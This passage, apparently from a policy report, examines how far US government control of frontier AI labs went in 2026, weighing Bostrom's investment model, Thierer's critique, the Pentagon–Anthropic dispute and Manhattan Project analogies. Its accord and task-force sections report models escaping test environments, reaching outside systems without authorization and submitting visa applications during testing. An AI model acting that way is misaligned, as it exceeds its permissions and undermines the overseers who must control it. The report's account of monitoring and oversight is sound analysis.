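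Foreign shareholders would also get some of the profits and some say over the company, so their governments might feel less need to race against it or sabotage it. Bostrom admits that this isn't currently enough to make US rivals give up their own projects.

The Fable 5 order of June 2026 suggests why, since it cut off foreign nationals regardless of who owned Anthropic's shares. A foreign government that wanted reliable access to the best models would still have wanted its own models. Bostrom expects the host country to impose such restrictions, but points out that a national project would give other countries even less, since they would have neither the models nor the profits.

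### Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat

Much of the case for leaving ownership with the companies is that governments and companies are more likely to agree to it. Bostrom thinks current AI companies would prefer open investment to nationalization, and private investors could pay for most of it. A company can also start under existing corporate law without waiting for Congress to fund a project or for governments to negotiate a treaty.

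Some people have proposed an international AGI laboratory like CERN, the European center for particle physics. It could be fairer than an American Manhattan Project and more acceptable to other major powers. But CERN does basic physics and has few secrets to protect. An AGI laboratory with staff from many countries, some of whom might have diplomatic protections, would struggle to keep its code and weights from spies. It would also need a lot of public money and might develop models more slowly than a company.

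Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network, is closer to Bostrom's model. Its member countries held shares, earned a return and voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use of the system. The United States dominated it at first, but other members later gained influence. Private individuals couldn't invest, which Bostrom considers a weakness because it left out the people who might defend the project's property.

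He also suspects that ordinary property law would hold up better than a new agreement between governments. The Quebec Agreement offers some support, since Congress ended the atomic exchange with Britain in 1946. A foreign shareholder whose property the government takes can at least sue in an American court, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation. But compensation wouldn't restore the shareholder's say over AGI, which is half of what the model promises.

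Bostrom concedes that other governments might have good reasons to prefer a venture like Intelsat. An official collaboration might seem more legitimate than a foreign company, and members could more easily avoid paying American tax on their share of the profits. None of these arrangements would by itself prevent competing projects. The Soviet Union and its allies, for example, set up their own network, Intersputnik, alongside Intelsat.

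### Two vetoes

A plan needs only the government's approval in a national project, but if a company owns the model, the company and the host government both have to agree. Bostrom calls this "a kind of dual veto". The company can decline to build or release a model it thinks is too dangerous, and the government can block one that fails its standards.

Anthropic and the government each used something like a veto in 2026. Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of its models, and a few months later the government forced Fable 5 offline. If Anthropic had been a state agency, its managers would have worked for the government that wanted those uses and would have found it much harder to refuse.

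A veto works only on plans that its holder knows about, and a company that wanted to use an unreleased model to gain political power wouldn't ask permission. Bostrom wants political elites to own shares so that they will defend the company against seizure. This could also weaken the government's veto, because officials who own shares would lose money by blocking the company's most profitable model.

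The main objection in the published discussion was that the proposal resembles the status quo and does little to stop a company from abusing its power. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* lists similar complaints, including that the proposal doesn't address misuse or AI systems that escape human control. Bostrom replied that governments could add rules and watch the companies closely. He also said that officials in charge of a government laboratory might use AGI to seize power too. He accepted that people who want to stop AGI need a different plan.

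Bostrom's reply is reasonable as a comparison with a national project, but he largely concedes the objection. Protection against abuse would have to come from the government's rules, which he calls the other half of the picture and leaves outside the paper's scope.

Like Aschenbrenner, he says that ordinary regulation may be too slow if AI improves very quickly. The company might then need to meet regularly with a government task force, host government representatives in its offices or answer to a standing oversight board. At the extreme, it could enter a public-private partnership.

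### Thierer's case against any government stake

Thierer rejects all of this in a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalization. His term "soft" nationalization covers government shares in AI companies and "partnerships" that give the state part of their profits. He thinks both assume that AI is too important to leave to competition.

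He expects government ownership to slow innovation because officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. Nobody can reliably pick these in advance, and some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. Companies would also learn to please politicians, which he thinks would waste effort and weaken the United States against China. He credits the American lead to private investment and open competition.

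Thierer's strongest source is Alfred Kahn, an economist who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes under pressure "to protect the health of the companies it regulates". President Jimmy Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the board served the airlines' interests so thoroughly that the government should abolish it, and he helped Congress do so.

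The essay's last argument is that officials with a stake in an AI company could press it to change its models' answers about politics. Thierer points to Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), who threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and comedians' jokes about President Trump. The FCC doesn't own those broadcasters, so licensing can give officials this kind of power without public ownership. An AI regulator that could block a model's release might apply the same kind of pressure.

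Thierer would rely on broad taxes and general regulations instead, and he is quick to see nationalization in stronger measures. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* reports that he wrote that a 2026 draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn "flirts with the idea of nationalization of AI labs". But the essay doesn't explain which general rule would deal with a model that can break into computer networks, or who would help a company protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service.

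### Testing the telephone example

According to the R Street Institute essay, government control of American communications created protected monopolies, stagnant markets and fewer choices. Thierer had made the argument about telephones in detail three decades earlier in *Unnatural Monopoly* (1994), which traced the rise of AT&T, the parent company of the Bell System, and blamed the government for ending competition.

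Alexander Graham Bell's patents protected AT&T from competition until they expired in 1893 and 1894. In 1895 the United States had 4.8 telephones per 1,000 people. More than 3,000 competitors entered the market over the next few years, and by 1910 there were 82 telephones per 1,000 people. AT&T's return on investment fell from an average of 46% in the late 1800s to 8% in 1906. Competition can't explain all of the growth in telephones, but these figures make it hard to argue that the telephone had to be a monopoly.

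On July 31, 1918, during the First World War, the federal government took control of the telephone system for a year. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes the takeover as closer to a change of management than of ownership, and even the managers mostly stayed. Postmaster General Albert Burleson told the companies to carry on as usual, and later handed daily operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. The government guaranteed AT&T's dividend and took on the risks of running the system.

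Burleson believed in a single national network. He ordered companies to proceed with mergers and approved 34 consolidations of competing services. He also raised prices, and long-distance rates had risen about 20% by January 1919. Thierer calculates that AT&T received about $42 million of the $50 million in increases that Burleson approved. State regulators objected to the higher rates, and the government returned the system to its owners in the summer of 1919.

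Much of this supports Thierer. Janson and Yoo also conclude that governments run communications networks best when the technology is fairly stable, the risks are well understood and the service needs little new investment. Frontier AI meets none of those conditions. Janson and Yoo disagree with Thierer about the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, in which AT&T agreed to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union and to connect competitors to its long-distance lines. Thierer thinks the deal encouraged companies to divide the country into local monopolies, while Janson and Yoo think it restrained AT&T better than most historians recognize, until Burleson pushed the industry toward mergers.

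But the example is weaker evidence about public ownership than Thierer's essay suggests. The lasting monopoly was a private company that the government "supervised and never owned", in the words of Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That*. Thierer himself thought price regulation did much more to end competition than the year of federal control did.

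Evidence that AT&T's monopoly held back technology is mixed. When AT&T tried to stop customers from attaching the Hush-A-Phone, a harmless piece of plastic that fitted over the end of a telephone, the FCC sided with the company until a federal court overruled the agency. But AT&T also invented the transistor, as American Heritage notes.

This history is a bigger problem for the single-company version of Bostrom's model. In that version, the government could subsidize AGI Corp, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips and waive antitrust law so that AGI Corp could buy those competitors. AT&T gained much of its dominance through similar government favors while remaining privately owned. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

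### Where Bostrom and Thierer disagree

Bostrom accepts a partnership with the state if the risks become serious enough, but Thierer does not. They disagree mostly because they expect AI to be different things. Thierer compares it with telephones, broadcasting and the internet, where he thinks competition served the public well and close ties between companies and officials benefited the companies. Bostrom agrees that competition would be the natural choice if AGI were an ordinary general-purpose technology. But he takes seriously the possibility that a company will need to slow down to keep a superintelligent system under control, with government officials close enough to respond within days.

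The Fable 5 episode fits Bostrom's account somewhat better. A clear statute of the kind Thierer might accept could have made the shutdown more orderly, but officials would still have had to work closely with Anthropic to judge the repair.

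## How far US government control had gone by the end of 2026

In August 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predicted that the US government would gain control of frontier AI gradually, and thought a new Manhattan Project was unlikely. They expected officials to use one policy tool after another as their worries about national security grew, and to take over a company only as a last resort. Cheng and Katzke called this soft nationalization, and presented it as a forecast rather than a recommendation.

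Cheng and Katzke's argument depends on what the government wants. It cares about the uses of AI that affect military power, such as hacking and weapons development, and about keeping them from China. It has much less interest in the rest of a lab's business. If contracts and orders give officials the control they want, ownership adds legal and political trouble for little gain. Cheng and Katzke also expected the government to avoid slowing American AI research unless rivals such as China agreed to slow down too.

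They listed 13 sets of levers in four groups:

- Through management and governance, the government could monitor a lab's daily work, tie its research to national security projects or, at the far end, run the lab.
- Through operational control, it could limit large research projects, make labs vet their customers, forbid some uses or decide who gets computing capacity.
- Security and containment measures include mandatory cybersecurity practices, secrecy rules for research and restrictions on staff. In extreme cases, researchers would have to work for the government.
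- Financial levers include buying shares in the labs and taxing them differently from other companies.

Three invented scenarios show how much government control different events might provoke. In the mildest, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of American researchers in 2027 with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. In the middle one, Chinese drone swarms push Washington in 2029 to tie the labs closely to the defense industry. Only in the third, set in 2035, does the government take full ownership, and that applies just to a biotech start-up whose AI makes deadly viruses easy to design.

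A reader objected that the forecast treats AI like an ordinary technology. The reader argued that if officials became very worried about superintelligence, they would find a way past the economic and legal obstacles and end up with something much like full nationalization. Cheng and Katzke replied that policymakers might need three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers already were, and would try many of the levers in the meantime. The end of 2026 is still early on that schedule.

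Before Cheng and Katzke made their prediction, President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI had already used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review. President Trump dropped that approach when he returned to office, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the end of Biden's AI policies among his achievements. Federal control was therefore lower at the start of 2026 than when Cheng and Katzke wrote.

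### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The fullest account of this dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

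In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first and that the law on the second hadn't caught up with AI. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

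Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. That ban went far beyond the statute he relied on, which covers only purchases for national security systems. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

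The restrictions were only clauses in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model running on military systems. It could still exert influence through training, which shapes which requests a model will carry out, and through its choice of what to build next. The Pentagon could test each new model before approving it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had also suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A military commander would understandably find that unacceptable, even if the calls were rare.

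#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different supply-chain laws. In California, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and had denied it a fair process. The government's whole written case was a four-page memo by Michael. Two days after writing it, he emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new draft contract and said "we are very close here". The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

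The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April, the court declined to suspend the label during what it called an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to keep the model from doing national security work that the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

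Together, the rulings let the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of defense work but not punish other companies for dealing with it elsewhere. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, thinks Lin gave the military too little. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier taking on vital military work and then reserving control over lawful uses of its product. That concern is reasonable for a customer, but Lin left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else, which addresses most of it.

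The Pentagon gained the right to decide which lawful military uses a model may serve wherever a supplier accepted the new contract clause. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Anthropic resisted pressure to give up that right, kept its terms and lost the Pentagon as a customer. In June Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that took the Pentagon's side. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a chain of command that runs from the public through the elected president to the soldier and does not include suppliers.

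### Mythos and the request for early access

Less than six weeks after Trump's ban, the government was working with Anthropic again. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations its new model, Claude Mythos, to defend computer networks. The company withheld the model from the public. According to the court record, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. Amodei met White House officials on April 17. According to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model while the White House budget office wrote rules for other agencies.

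Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos. The government learned about the model and got access to it early, but only at Anthropic's invitation. The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic nevertheless conceded the central premise of state control by treating some capabilities as too dangerous for an ordinary product launch. That goes a little far, because a company can think a launch needs special care without thinking that officials should be in charge of it. But after Mythos, labs had a harder time arguing that their releases concerned no one else.

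Trump's executive order of June 2 asks every leading developer for some of this access. It encourages them to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a new model before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. The government would test models under classified conditions and keep companies' information confidential. The order doesn't require developers to get a license or permission before releasing a model, so they could release one that had failed the government's tests.

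The government hoped companies would make this promise, though they may have felt less free to refuse than the text suggests. The Cairo Review mentions reports that several AI executives believed officials now expected early access and regular consultation around major launches. The president had ordered every agency to drop Anthropic, which gave other firms good reason to cooperate. The administration also seemed unsure how openly to describe the arrangement. The Commerce Department published a page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary testing, but soon took it down.

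### The Fable 5 order

Ten days after the executive order, officials stopped relying on requests and used export control law to force Claude Fable 5 offline, because early access had given them no power to hold it back. For 18 days, the legal order gave the government, instead of Anthropic, the right to decide on release and to switch a model off. Officials lifted the order only after testing the repair, so Fable 5 in effect had official approval when it returned, although no law provides for such approval.

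The order forbidding access by foreign nationals fits the 2024 forecast better than any other action in 2026. It limited who Anthropic's customers could be and, because it also covered the company's foreign employees, restricted its staff. The forecast that Washington wouldn't slow American research held up only narrowly, since Anthropic could still train new models but couldn't sell its best one.

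The Cairo Review describes officials, cloud providers and the lab improvising a decision. It predicted that the confusion would lead to clearer authority, mandatory reporting and a formal review of new models, because officials who find gaps in their powers usually ask for more. It also warned that foreign customers might turn to freely downloadable models, especially Chinese ones, that Washington can't switch off. By December the first prediction had not come true at the federal level. In the fall the administration set up a new body to deal with AI risks, but the companies' commitments remained voluntary.

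### Talk of equity stakes

Trump said in early June that he was interested in public stakes in the leading labs. The discussion continued into the summer with Sam Altman's 5% proposal, but by early December the administration had announced no stake in a frontier lab. According to news outlets, the fall agreement with the companies covered safety controls, not ownership.

Private investors were meanwhile making such stakes more expensive. In late September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At those values, 5% of the two companies would be worth about $170 billion. Companies with that much private money available don't need to sell shares to the government, so it would probably have to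 get a stake as a gift, in exchange for a favor, or through pressure.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Over the summer, several labs disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached external computer systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta reported incidents of their own. On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which later White House statements list under SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell access to frontier models through their clouds, were not among the signatories.

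*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies accepted. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all three.

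The company sets up every layer itself. The accord created no new legal duties, though the signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it more as finished.

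#### The task force and its deadlines

The administration soon put more pressure on AI companies. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that on October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, headed by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. The task force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman. It told AI companies to report rogue behavior and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

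The task force's leaders warned that delays in reporting and failures to take responsibility would "not be tolerated". But the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Michael, who had written the memo against Anthropic, took on the job of building a system through which labs would warn the government of breaches, hacks and ways around their safeguards.

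On December 3 the task force and the six companies set deadlines under the accord. Each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

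These dates make it possible to check whether a company has done what it promised, which was hard in September, but they do little to establish how well the company must do it. The companies write the minimum standards and choose the auditors, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Public companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law sets the standards for those audits and punishes false accounts.

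### Which rights moved

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Government or company action | Decision right | Who gained it | Means | Position in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" clause, January | Which lawful military uses a model may serve | Pentagon | Contract | Applies to suppliers that accept it; Anthropic did not |
| Ban and supply-chain-risk label, February and March | Whether Anthropic may supply the government and its contractors | President and defense secretary | Law and pressure | One court blocked the ban and one label; another upheld a second label for defense work |
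| Limited release of Mythos, April | Who may use the model | Nobody; Anthropic kept it | Company's own choice | Officials received briefings and access |
| Order on early access, June 2 | Seeing and testing a model before release | Government, alongside the company | Promise, with some pressure | Voluntary |
| Fable 5 order, June 12 | Releasing a model and switching it off | Government, for 18 days | Law | Lifted on June 30 |
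| Remarks on equity stakes, June | Owning shares | Nobody | Talk | No announced stake in a frontier lab |
| White House accord, September 29, with December deadlines | Checking a company's safety controls | Auditors and board members chosen by the companies | Promise | First deadline on December 31 |
| Demand for incident reports, October | Learning about rogue behavior | Government, if companies comply | Pressure | Reporting system planned |

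Officials mostly gained information and a say over their own purchases. They acquired no general right to approve training or to get priority use of a lab's computers. They hold only the copies of model weights that they or their contractors obtained through agreements. So of the three tasks, development stayed almost entirely with the companies. The government intervened most in production, when it stopped the sale of Fable 5, and in maintenance, when it examined the repair.

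Both actions that relied on legal force targeted Anthropic, and an Anthropic model also prompted the October demand for reports. This makes it harder to interpret the year's actions as a policy toward the whole industry. Anthropic had the most capable model for hacking and disclosed its problems, so it would have attracted attention under any administration. But Lin also found that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. Cheng and Katzke assumed that the government would choose policy tools to protect national security, and their forecast doesn't account for officials using one to punish a company. The judges in Washington, D.C., were more willing than Lin to accept the Pentagon's security reasons, so the courts haven't settled how much of the dispute was about security.

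### Partnership, soft nationalization or self-regulation

The administration prefers to call its approach a partnership, and some evidence supports this. Companies gave officials early access to models, government researchers tested safeguards, and the task force meets the labs to agree on deadlines. Anthropic and the government worked together on Mythos while fighting in court. But the accord has no shared project, no budget, and no terms dividing costs and risks, all of which were part of NASA's cargo program and Belfield's plan. Individual contracts, such as the Pentagon's $200 million agreement with Anthropic, come closer, although they mostly make the government a customer.

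The Cairo Review argues that soft nationalization is already under way. It predicts that officials will first demand information, then set conditions for training and release, and then tie the labs into defense work through secure facilities and priority access to chips. Several events of 2026 fit these stages. The labs gave officials more information than a year earlier, the government briefly controlled a release, and the Pentagon made broad military use a condition of its contracts. A lab that expects the government to block a launch may also delay it without an order, and outsiders would never see that influence.

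Government control did not grow steadily. Officials cut the requested access period from 90 days to 30 before the order was signed, lifted the Fable 5 controls within three weeks, and lost much of the supply-chain case in California. Cheng and Katzke's model would predict stronger measures after the summer's incidents, but Trump asked for promises instead. Their forecast that no takeover would come has been right so far, but someone who expected the government to do very little would have predicted the same.

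Self-regulation best describes the companies' ordinary federal safety duties at the end of 2026. Basu reads the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's official response to the failures. Trump had also signed an order in December 2025 to protect AI companies from differing state laws, so the administration was trying to limit the states' control as well as its own. The description fits less well in a crisis, because the government can take a company's main product off the market with one letter.

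The October demand for incident reports and the December deadlines could still lead to firmer government control. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the last deadline. If a company has missed a deadline by then, officials would have to overlook it, ask Congress for a law, or look for another emergency power like the one they used in June, because the accord provides no penalty.

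## Whether the two historical models fit frontier AI

At the end of 2026 the US government still had no project to build a frontier model, but officials had been comparing AI to the Manhattan Project for some time. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) cites this remark as part of her evidence that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over dozens of others, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials. In a 2019 essay, *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina had already warned that famous examples make a proposal seem likely to succeed when it may not be.

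*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison usually point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, develops quickly and unpredictably, and is largely in private hands. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study the Manhattan Project, but copying it would require a closer similarity between AI and nuclear technology.

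### Known science and a known goal

The Army took over the bomb project in 1942, after about half a century of research into atoms and their nuclei. Martin and Halina conclude that the project needed very little new physics, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence. They slightly understate the difficulty of building the bomb, since Enrico Fermi's team didn't achieve the first chain reaction until December 1942. Still, physicists could work out from theory that a bomb was possible and roughly what it would need.

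Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, offer a way to judge whether AI has reached the same point. Early in a field, progress depends on a few insights that more money can't speed up. In 1932, they argue, the government could have spent 40% of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide up the problem. Ten years later, physicists could list separate jobs, such as enriching uranium and shaping the explosives, and give each one to a different team. Levin and Maas call this stage a runway. They thought AI probably hadn't reached it, partly because no AI lab had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year. They reasoned that Silicon Valley would be investing far more if anyone could show convincingly that a short, intense effort could produce AGI.

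Silicon Valley now invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so by that test AI is on the runway. The test isn't conclusive, because investors can be wrong and much of the money pays for serving today's customers. Governments can also be wrong, as in the AI program that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded at about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993, which Levin and Maas consider badly premature. But for building more capable models, the difference that Martin and Halina saw has largely disappeared. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, by Major General Jake Kwon and the researcher Benjamin Jensen, describes a race to refine and scale up known mathematics and designs.

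The difference still holds for controlling the models, because nobody can yet list the engineering tasks that would make a superintelligent system safe. A crash project would therefore probably advance capability more than safety.

The goal is also less clear than it was in 1945. After the first bomb test, everyone on the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded, while researchers don't agree on how to recognize AGI. A defender of the comparison can answer that governments choose how to define success. The Congressional Research Service lists five official goals for Apollo, including preeminence in space and scientific exploration of the Moon, which are as vague as the goals in AI policy. Kennedy picked the one that people could see and set a deadline for it. An AI project could do the same, for example by aiming for a model that passes a fixed set of research tasks.

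Reaching that target wouldn't end the work, though, because rivals would keep improving their own models. Work on nuclear weapons also continued after the bomb test, and the far more powerful hydrogen bomb followed in the 1950s. The critics are still right about this difference, and it matters because a project that finishes gives the state an obvious moment to return its emergency powers. For frontier AI, Congress would have to write an end date into the law.

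### One customer or a billion

The government was the only customer for both the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, so neither Groves nor NASA had to think about what strangers would do with the product. AI, by contrast, is used by more than a billion people. Gibbons points out that a president who launches nuclear weapons causes the harm directly, while a company head who releases a model enables harm that users may cause later.

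In 2024 the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok used this difference to argue against Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project. Tabarrok accepted that AGI was coming, that it would automate all cognitive jobs and that armies would need it. But armies also need electricity, steel and computers, he argued, and the government buys those like anyone else. The government protects only the last few steps of making a weapon. A country with plenty of electricity still can't build a B-2 bomber without the right engineers and blueprints. Nuclear weapons are an exception because the government oversees so much of their supply chain. Tabarrok expected AI to be more like electricity, with armed forces adding their own secret data and tools to a product that everyone can buy.

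His argument depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon. In 2024 he could cite Aschenbrenner's figures that GPT-4 solved about 2% of a set of real programming problems by itself and 14% to 23% inside a purpose-built agent. Fable 5 needed much less help, since Amazon's researchers got exploit code from it without adding any secret military component. The commercial product is already close to being a weapon for hacking, but an army still has to add classified information to use it for logistics or war planning, so the comparison with electricity fits those uses better.

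Another problem, raised by one of Tabarrok's readers, is that a rival could get around chip restrictions by stealing a model's finished weights. A government can't easily stop a rival from generating electricity, but it can restrict the chips needed to train a frontier model, so it has a strong reason to guard the weights from spies. This is a good argument for strict security at the labs, but it doesn't show that the government should be the main customer or the owner. A project that served only the government would give up most of what people use AI for.

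### Who pays

In their peak years, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American GDP. Levin and Maas calculated in 2020 that the same share would be about $80 billion a year, and thought the private sector effectively couldn't afford such an effort. Martin and Halina thought such sums required a wealthy state, probably at war. Private companies proved both claims wrong within a few years.

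*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Their spending in that quarter alone was more than the government would spend in a peak year of a new Manhattan Project, which at 0.4% of GDP would be about $130 billion.

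Other estimates count different things. Torsten Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts capital spending by the large cloud companies at 1.4% of GDP in 2025 and reports that analysts expect about 3% a year from 2027 to 2029. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that all the AI data centers planned in the United States, including their chips and power supply, will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, a larger share of the economy than the canal, railroad or highway booms took. The economics newsletter Apricitas (2026) counts spending on data centers, computers and software of every kind.

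| Spending | Share of US GDP | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | Government |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | Government |
| Large cloud companies, 2025 (Slok) | 1.4% | Companies |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 (from Fitzgerald's total) | About 2.3% | Companies, partly with borrowed money |
| Data centers, computers and all software, early 2026 (Apricitas) | 3.5% | Mostly companies |
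| US AI buildout, yearly average for 2025–2032 (Van Nieuwerburgh) | 3.6% (projected) | Companies and outside investors |

The 2.3% figure uses the GDP implied by an estimate, quoted in Fortune (2026), that $646 billion was about 2% of GDP. The figure overstates American AI spending because the four companies also build abroad and Amazon's total includes warehouses. Even if only half of the money went to AI in the United States, the share would be nearly three times that of either historical project. News sites prefer to compare total spending, which is less informative. TechRadar (2026), for example, compares $1.6 trillion invested in AI worldwide over more than a decade, since 2013, with $36 billion for the Manhattan Project, a single wartime program.

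In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) considers this the decisive difference. He writes that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" pay for today's dangerous technology, and repeats a colleague's observation that closing the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. He expands the argument in a Financial Times column, which Al Bayan published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026). There he describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state industrial policy and AI as a product of Silicon Valley's search engines and advertising systems. Because the people who warn about AI also sell it, the public suspects them of wanting regulation to protect their own market position.

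Van Nieuwerburgh's figures support Tooze's colorful account of the financing. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of five large technology companies to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. The five increasingly rely on leases, private loans and separate companies that own the data centers, so a sudden halt would also hurt lenders and landlords.

The nuclear arms race also made money for companies. Tooze notes that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on it between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, and that contractors who received much of the money worked hard to keep Washington worried. But those contractors depended on government orders. DuPont would have lost only a one-dollar fee if Groves had closed Hanford. The AI companies have investors and customers of their own, so the government can't steer them just by threatening to stop paying.

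### Starting with an industry

Groves had to create most of what he commanded, and the Army built whole towns around its laboratories and plants in less than two years. Martin and Halina find it remarkable that the Manhattan Project went from a standstill to two kinds of working bomb in three years. The project benefited from the many leading European physicists who had fled to the United States in the 1930s, and the war made it possible to direct nearly all of the relevant experts toward one goal. AI researchers, by contrast, work for competing companies with different aims.

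The Manhattan Project and Apollo also hired established companies, so their contrast with frontier AI is smaller than it looks. But none of those companies was already selling atomic bombs or Moon landings, while the AI labs already sell what a national project would build. A government could do work the labs leave undone or take over what they do, but it wouldn't be starting the field.

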